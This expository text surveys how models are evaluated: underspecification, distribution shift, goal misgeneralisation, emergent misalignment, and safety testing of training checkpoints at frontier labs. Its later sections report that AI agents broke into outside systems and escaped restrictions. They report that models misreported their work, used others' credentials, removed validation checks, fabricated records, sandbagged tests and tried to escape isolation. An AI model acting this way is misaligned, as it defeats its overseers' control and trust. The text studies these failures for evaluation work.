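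Language models with similar test scores can also differ in how much they rely on gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early transformer, five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 models agreed with human judgements about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. To measure reliance on stereotypes, the researchers checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". They did the same for other professions and correlated the ratings with the share of women in each profession. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models.

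In 2019, Thomas McCoy and colleagues found an even wider range among 100 copies of BERT fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary held-out pairs, accuracy was always between 83.6% and 84.8%. On pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second does not follow from the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

### Evidence that familiar and shifted accuracy rise together

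Held-out accuracy probably helps predict accuracy on other data, since developers have made so much progress by improving it. The strongest evidence for this comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), in which Miller, Taori and colleagues trained over 3,000 models and tested them on both familiar data and data with a distribution shift. They converted each accuracy p to its probit, the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, and plotted each model's probit on the shifted data against its probit on the familiar data. The points often lay almost exactly on a straight line.

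For the new ImageNet test set of Recht and colleagues, the line relating held-out to shifted accuracy explained 99.6% of the variation in shifted accuracy. It explained 98.4% for satellite photographs taken years after the training images, with each model scored on the region where it did worst. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it explained 88% among models pretrained on ImageNet but only 54% among models trained from scratch. On a copy of CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues found that changing a model's size, amount of training data or training length moved it along the line without changing the line.

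They offered a simple theory of why this happens. Suppose the examples of two classes form round clouds in a space with d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ and with a spread of σ in every direction. A linear classifier is defined by a direction θ of length 1, and its accuracy on familiar data has a probit of θ·μ/σ. Now let the shift move the first centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, move the other centre to the opposite point, and multiply the spread by γ. The new accuracy satisfies:

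probit(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(old accuracy) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ)

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any direction fixed in advance. The product θ·Δ is typically around 1/√d, or 0.01 when d is 10,000, so the last term is close to zero and all the classifiers fall close to one line. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy on familiar data gets about 82% on the shifted data, and one with 99% gets about 95%, so the more accurate classifier is still ahead after the shift.

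By the same formula, the line should fail when the shift lies along a direction that some classifiers use and others don't, because θ·Δ is then no longer small and differs between classifiers with equal accuracy on familiar data. A shortcut that stops working is a shift of this kind. The theory also assumes that the shift leaves the shape of the clouds unchanged. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. The line explained 93% of the variation when the noise varied in the same pattern as the images, but only 44% when the noise was equal in every direction.

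Camelyon17, one of their own data sets, showed no clear line. It contains images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals, and models must detect tumours in images from a hospital left out of training, which prepares and scans its tissue differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals used in training, accuracy on the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

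### Evidence that they can move in opposite directions

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that on Camelyon17, models with higher accuracy on the familiar hospitals could have lower accuracy on the new one. They took ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seed and retrained the last layer of each with ten further seeds for one to ten epochs, giving 1,000 models. Within most of the ten groups, accuracy on the new hospital tended to fall as accuracy on the familiar ones rose, though accuracy on the familiar ones varied only slightly. The pattern became much clearer when they added models trained with a penalty for relying on the same features as each other.

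They argue that earlier studies missed this because of how those studies chose their models. When they kept only the models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten groups together, the downward trend disappeared, leaving what looked like wide variation in accuracy on shifted data at a single level of accuracy on familiar data. A study that tunes every model for the highest validation score before comparing them would discard the models that could reveal a trade-off.

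Teney and colleagues also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other data sets. One was Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird. The checkpoints selected by early stopping on familiar data were different from those that did best on shifted data. They say it is difficult to estimate how common such cases are, so their results show that the line can fail but not how often.

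A positive correlation across a whole test set can also hide a negative one within part of it. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to detect abnormalities in chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. The models' accuracy on the four familiar collections had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on all 71,433 test images from the fifth, but −0.60 with their accuracy on a subset of 55,000 of those images. This can happen if large gains on the remaining images outweigh small losses on the subset. For example, if a model that is more accurate on the familiar collections does 2 points worse on 77% of the test images and 20 points better on the other 23%, its overall accuracy is about 3 points higher.

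Salaudeen and colleagues found the subset with a program that searched for such a reversal, so its size doesn't measure how often patients would be worse off with the more accurate model. But the reversal also appeared in models that the search had not used, so it was not just an accident of the search. Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation, and certain conditions of the lining of the lungs were more common in the chosen images. The result varied greatly between data sets. On PACS, where models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons have to recognise sketches, the largest subset with a clear inverse correlation contained only 6% of the images.

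*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular benchmarks show accuracy on the line because they don't contain shifts that make a shortcut harmful. The trend may therefore reflect which shifts researchers have chosen to test.

The line is most likely to hold when the new data come from a similar process and the same features still predict the label, as with a second set of ImageNet photographs. It is more likely to fail when a feature's relationship to the label changes, or when the training data come from so few sources that the model can't separate the subject from the way one hospital stains its slides. The size of the accuracy gap between models also matters. BiT was over 10 points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images and beat it on every stress test in the table, as Miller and colleagues would predict. Among copies of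 ResNet-50 that differed by a tenth of a point, held-out accuracy did not predict the results of the distorted-image tests. Developers choosing between the last few candidates are usually comparing models with similarly small gaps.

### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

In reinforcement learning, an underspecified reward can produce an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in a 2022 paper using CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent got a reward for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level.

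If the coin is at the end of every training level, an agent earns the same reward whether it learns to get the coin or to go to the end. Testing it on new levels from the same generator doesn't show which goal it learned, because the coin is at the end there too. When researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal.

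Unlike in reward hacking, the reward was correct on every training level, but the levels were too alike. Placing the coin at random in just a few per cent of them made the failure much less common, because running to the end then sometimes failed to earn the reward.

A second game shows that the cause need not be a fixed position. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training, keys were scarcer than chests, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In levels with more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need. Both games are far simpler than the tasks people give to language models, and a human could spot the ambiguity in both by looking at the levels. It is harder to list the goals that would have earned the same reward across thousands of programming tasks.

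### Emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning data usually cover only one kind of task, so the fine-tuning loss gives almost no weight to most of what users might ask. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning can substantially change how a model responds to those other requests. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without mentioning the flaw.

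Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and on held-out coding requests it did so more than 80% of the time. They also asked it open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning that they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that the team had chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. The team called the effect emergent misalignment.

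The team also trained another copy of GPT-4o to produce the same insecure code, but in these examples the user said they needed it for a computer security class. This copy gave almost no misaligned answers. The two models had learned to write much the same code, so the difference seems to come from what the examples implied about the assistant, which deceived the user in the first set and did as the user asked in the second.

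Later work found higher rates. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned smaller open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. These models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time, compared with about 6% for an open model trained on insecure code. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. In January 2026, an extended study by Betley and colleagues in *Nature* reported a rate of about 50% with GPT-4.1, a newer model than GPT-4o. These rates depend on the questions and on another language model's judgement of the answers, so they don't estimate how often an ordinary user would see such a reply.

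In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues examined why a model trained to give bad medical advice learns to be harmful in general. They trained a model to give bad advice only on medical questions by adding a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, training produced a generally misaligned model. That model reached a lower loss for the same size of change in the weights, and it degraded less when the researchers added noise to the weights. A developer comparing the two models by their loss on medical examples would therefore have had a slight reason to prefer the generally misaligned one.

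The damage can be easy to repair once someone notices it. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored a misaligned model's normal behaviour. They had found the problem by asking the model questions outside its fine-tuning task. The held-out loss on that task does not include such questions.

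## Capability and safety tests run on checkpoints

Developers also run capability and safety evaluations on saved checkpoints, because the loss on a model's training task may not reflect harmful answers to other questions.

| | Held-out loss | Capability evaluation | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Text from the same sources as the training data | Tasks that need the ability, such as finding a flaw in a program | Situations that could lead to harm, such as an agent without permission for its next step |
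| What the score measures | Probability of each token | Success at the task | Whether the behaviour is acceptable |
| Average or worst case | Average | Usually the best performance testers can get | How often failures occur, and the worst one testers can find |
| Effort to draw the behaviour out | None | As much as testers can afford | Anything from ordinary prompts to a long search for failures |

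An average success rate can understate a dangerous ability. If a model breaks into a test server in 2% of its attempts, an attacker who can try 50 times has a 64% chance of at least one success. The effort testers put into drawing out an ability also matters, because a model may do poorly either because it lacks the ability or because it didn't use it. Refusing to write an attack program is a good result in a safety evaluation, but it provides almost no evidence about capability, since the model may have been able to write the program.

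OpenAI tested its GPT-6.2 models for both capability and safety. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the models. In one capability test, the model gets the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment and has to find the cause. In another, it has to shorten the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy. The safety evaluations, as OpenAI describes them, check whether agents get around explicit denials, hide obstacles that kept them from finishing a task, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents.

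### Small test suites at fixed intervals

The tests that need the least computation run automatically throughout pretraining. For its first OLMo models, released in 2024, the Allen Institute for AI ran a set of multiple-choice tests every 1,000 training steps, or about every 4 billion tokens. A run of 2.5 trillion tokens therefore produced about 600 sets of scores. These tests need little computation because the program only compares the probabilities the model gives to the listed answers, without having the model write any text. The team used the results to choose between network designs, learning-rate schedules and mixtures of training data.

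Even on a test of 1,000 questions, a one-point drop between neighbouring checkpoints may only be noise, while a steady decline over 20 checkpoints is probably real. The suites also consist of ordinary questions, without elicitation (work to draw out a model's abilities). They can show that a run is going badly but are a poor way to find out whether a model has learned to attack a computer network.

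### When dangerous-capability tests begin

Tests for dangerous abilities need specialists and secure test environments, so developers cannot run them every 1,000 steps and need a trigger for each round during training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares leading AI companies' policies for managing severe risks. The policies typically call for tests during training, before deployment and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development if safeguards are inadequate.

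The early policies scheduled tests by growth in effective compute, which is computation adjusted for improvements in training methods. A forum post titled *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* summarises the first version of OpenAI's framework, from 2023, which required tests at least every time effective compute doubled. Anthropic's first policy, also from 2023, required them after every fourfold increase, including in the middle of a run, and also every three months.

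Within a single run the model's size is fixed, so computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens processed. If a test is required each time computation grows fourfold, one test may come a quarter of the way through the run and the next only at the end, with three quarters of the run between them. If a test is required each time computation doubles, at most half of the run falls between tests.

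*A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* argues that this difference could matter. It cites research in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computation. Another ability might therefore change the risk within a threefold increase, and Anthropic's interval could miss it. In-context learning is not itself dangerous, so the example is a reason for caution but does not show that a particular danger would appear that fast. The assessment prefers OpenAI's interval only if the company can keep to it.

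A trigger based only on computation can miss large improvements, because fine-tuning and better tools can make a model much more capable with little extra computation. The second version of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, kept the fourfold rule but added a second trigger: six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Either trigger called for a full assessment.

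In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy again. Version 3 centres on Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A developer can therefore weaken its commitment to act on test results without testing any less.

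The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company to putting safeguards in place during development if a model reaches the Critical level of a dangerous capability, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers choose the intervals between tests. Companies that sign it agree to decide in advance what will trigger lighter tests, such as elapsed time, training computation or stage of development, and to carry out a fuller risk assessment before putting a model on the market. The code supports the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By the 6 × N × D rule, a model with 100 billion weights would pass that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

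Legal duties only partly cover unfinished models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for complying with the EU and Californian laws, applies to covered models that the company has deployed externally. It also applies to some models used only inside the company, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. AISI offers to help develop better practices but does not seek to impose requirements.

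### Abilities that an unfinished checkpoint hides

A dangerous-capability test in the middle of a run can give a falsely reassuring result. The learning rate is still high, so the weights have not settled. A checkpoint that has only been pretrained may also respond to a chemistry question by writing more questions, as if continuing an exam paper, even when it could predict the answer. Scores on some tests stay at chance until the loss falls below a threshold that the run has not reached.

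Testers can deal with the second problem by fine-tuning a copy of the checkpoint. Under its first framework, OpenAI was to fine-tune models for the dangerous capability, then test them with and without safeguards. The version without safeguards gives the better estimate of the underlying ability. The difference between the results indicates how much the safeguards help.

In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues tested how well fine-tuning recovers a hidden ability. They trained language models to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to restore full performance without the password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations was often enough. When the researchers could score answers but had no demonstrations, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably.

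This is encouraging evidence about abilities the weights already support. But the researchers knew the ability was there because they had hidden it, and nobody can supply expert demonstrations of an attack that no human has yet devised. A short fine-tuning run also cannot reproduce the effect of months of further training, so developers need a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute, with tests at fourfold intervals, so a model that barely passed one round should still have been below the dangerous level at the next. This assumes that ability grows fairly smoothly with compute, and forecasts of individual abilities have often been poor.

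OpenAI acted on an uncertain result of this kind in August 2026. Its then-unreleased model Astra did well enough in preliminary evaluations that OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at that level could, for example, devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's development and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Acting before the ability is proven is sensible when better elicitation might still raise the score.

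Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it trained and evaluated smaller-scale versions to gather more evidence about how the model would behave. The reasons included the Astra results and a July incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. This account of the tests and the response is OpenAI's own.

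### Misalignment flags during reinforcement learning

During reinforcement learning, the model writes responses and takes actions at every step, which provides a constant supply of material for safety testing. OpenAI reports that it tracks misalignment flags across these steps. A flag marks behaviour that a monitor judges to conflict with the developer's intentions. The company uses the flags to investigate how training contributes to such behaviour and to help decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run.

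Suppose a monitor flags 3 of 10,000 responses early in a run and 12 of 10,000 later. The standard error of the difference is about √(3 + 12), or 3.9, so the rise of 9 is 2.3 standard errors and probably real. But a developer who makes 100 such comparisons should expect about two differences that large by chance. A single rise is therefore a reason to read the flagged responses and sample more responses. If the rise persists, the developer has a better reason to stop the run.

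Reward hacking can raise both the average reward and the number of flags from the monitor. The number of flags can also change because the tasks or the monitor changed, so a fair comparison of two checkpoints uses the same prompts and the same version of the monitor.

In its August announcement, OpenAI described a monitoring system with several stages. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring requires about 20% as much computation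 as the model use it monitors.

This takes far more resources than recording the loss, and it catches only what the monitor detects. OpenAI acknowledges that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that blocking an action limits what researchers can learn about what the model would have done. Its account of the flags gives no rates and no threshold for stopping a run, so outsiders cannot judge how strictly the company applies them.

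### Safety cases for training

By autumn 2026, OpenAI wanted developers to present the evidence for a training run as an organised argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to both deployment and development, which includes training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards.

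Capability evaluations can supply the simplest argument that a model is safe. If the model fails at every step of a cyberattack despite a serious effort to draw the ability out, the developer can argue that it can't cause that kind of harm. Once a model passes such tests, the developer has to show instead that the model won't use the ability harmfully or that the safeguards would stop it, which takes safety evaluations and tests of the safeguards.

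OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines cover training tasks and graders, and also recommend that developers store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, monitor runs live and pause them automatically after serious alerts, and use checkpoints from the run to attack their own containment systems.

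OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), also a self-reported account, says the company has since introduced safety cases. OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, it relies most on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain that the model is aligned. Teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to escape the isolated systems or reach the internet, which tests both the safeguards and the models.

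Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to relying on safety cases to control the speed of AI development. In the version he criticises, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it fails. He argues that this may come too late and ignores dangers that arise without deployment, such as the theft of research. He also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so judgements would be unprincipled and commercial pressure would tend to make approval a formality.

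OpenAI's proposal applies before training continues, so it partly addresses the point about timing, but it doesn't address the point about theory. A developer can document every test it ran and still lack a good argument that the results cover the situations that matter. Clear documentation would at least show a reviewer which claims rest on measurements and which on judgement.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

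On the day it published the guidelines, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) gives safety as the reason. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on how it reported its work to users.

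According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on alignment tests. It was not always honest about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models the week before, after an agent got past internet restrictions, but it said that GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case.

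OpenAI hopes to reuse the same base model for further reinforcement learning. If that is enough, the fault lay in the later training, and no pretraining loss could have revealed it. The decision is good evidence that alignment tests can change what a company releases. It is weaker evidence about the tests themselves, because OpenAI produced both the results and the standard the model failed to meet.

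According to the system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI released them anyway, so its decision must have depended on how large and serious the regression was, as well as on whether there was one.

### What a clean result rules out

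A safety evaluation that finds no failures still leaves room for a substantial failure rate. Suppose a model fails independently with probability p each time. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
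|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | About 300 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | About 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | About 1 |

So if people use a model a million times a day, 1,000 clean trials are compatible with about 3,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. The bound is much tighter than the one from the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality, which has to hold for every possible failure rate and so allows a rate of up to 3.9% after 1,000 clean trials.

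The trials also have to be independent. If testers run 20 scenarios 50 times each, and the scenario almost entirely determines whether the model fails, they have closer to 20 independent trials than 1,000. The limit is then about 14%. Adding scenarios would help much more than repeating the same ones.

The bound is also looser when the monitor misses some failures. If it catches 80% of them, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.37% after 1,000 trials without a flag. Like any held-out score, the bound applies only to situations like those in the test.

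Developers can actively search for failures. OpenAI gives auditor agents a lot of computation to look for ways a model might misbehave. An auditor changes the task or its environment, observes the model's response and adapts its next attempt. The auditors found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and making up replacement records without telling the user. One model also tried to escape its isolated environment to recover lost data.

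A search like this can find a failure that occurs once in ten million ordinary uses, but the share of attempts that trigger the failure doesn't estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use, because the auditor chose situations likely to provoke it. Random trials can estimate that rate but tend to miss rare failures, so a developer concerned about serious harm needs both methods.

### When a model recognises the test

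Language models can often detect that a situation is artificial from details such as a fictional company with no past emails or a tool that returns contradictory results. If the model then behaves differently, the test result is a poor estimate of its behavior in real use.

Tests can greatly underestimate a model's failure rate if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does, but misbehaves in 1% of other cases. Testers will measure a failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate in real use. For the same reason, 1,000 trials without a failure would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3% in real use, instead of 0.3%.

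Models appear to be recognizing tests more often. The system card that thezvi quotes reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. A researcher commenting on *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* says that a related tendency, "exploitative grader awareness", rises over the course of training in recent Anthropic models. If so, test scores could change across checkpoints partly because the model gets better at spotting the test.

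A model that recognizes a test could also distort capability evaluations by deliberately performing below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's high-level biology tests showed a slight regression from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra. An outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, and another, SecureBio, found a mixture of gains and losses. Thezvi thinks the best explanation is that the model sensed it was being tested and was less inclined to do well. The results fit that explanation, but different questions and scoring methods could also produce the disagreement, and the quoted parts of the card don't establish which explanation is correct.

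Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, which is less expected. In a study OpenAI describes, models that often reasoned about the test, which it calls metagaming, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. OpenAI's experiments suggest that part of the gap depends on what the model thinks the test is measuring. For example, a model might try to get around a warning it takes for part of a puzzle, but heed the same warning in real work.

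Models that scored better on this evaluation still tended to behave better in production, so the scores were useful for ranking models even though they didn't accurately predict how often each one would ignore a warning. If two checkpoints ignore warnings in 8% and 4% of tests, the second is probably the better choice, but a developer can't conclude that it will ignore warnings in 4% of real cases. The finding is self-reported and concerns one kind of behaviour. The ranking could be wrong for two models that differ greatly in how often they recognise a test.

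One remedy is to build tests from real use. OpenAI takes production conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. For tasks with tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses, based on a record of the original session. This makes the tasks more realistic and the comparison between models fair, but inconsistencies in the simulated responses can still reveal the test. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines also advise developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress.

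### When a test becomes part of the objective

A checkpoint's good result may also reflect luck if the developer chose the checkpoint for that result. Suppose 20 checkpoints each fail in 1% of cases, and each is tested on 200 independent scenarios. Each has a 13% chance of showing no failures, so there is a 94% chance that at least one of the 20 will show none. The zero-failure bound in its simple form therefore doesn't apply to a checkpoint chosen because it showed no failures.

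A fresh set of scenarios corrects for that luck. Training on the test, or on examples made to resemble it, causes a problem that is harder to correct, because it changes the model's weights. Suppose an evaluation shows that an agent deletes files without asking, and the developer adds training tasks that reward asking first. The agent may learn to ask before any destructive action, or only before deleting files. Both versions pass the original evaluation, but the second might still overwrite a database without asking.

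Developers adjust models in response to safety tests. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, OpenAI changed how both models respond to high-risk requests after it saw that the models had become easier to manipulate into answering. This is sensible, but once a developer has adjusted a model until its score recovers, the score is weaker evidence of how well the model would resist a new kind of manipulation.

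The same applies when safety training covers the behaviour that a later evaluation measures. In August 2026, OpenAI said that it was training its most capable models to be more honest about their actions and less inclined to exploit weaknesses in graders, and that it was doing so at more stages of training. Better honesty scores could mean that a model has become more honest in general, or only on tasks like those used in training. Testers can distinguish the two by testing the same principle in a different setting, for instance by using customer correspondence to test a model trained on programming work.

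OpenAI's auditor agents are another partial remedy because they can change their approach as a model changes. When an auditor exposes a gap in the existing tests, OpenAI checks the finding and builds a fixed evaluation from it, which researchers then use to compare models and test remedies. A fixed evaluation makes comparisons fair, but it also gives researchers a target to optimize for. To keep an independent check, a developer can leave some of the auditors' findings out of both training and checkpoint selection and use them only for a final test. This is hard to justify when the failures are serious, because the developer is choosing not to train directly on them. Auditors therefore have to keep finding new failures as developers train away the old ones.
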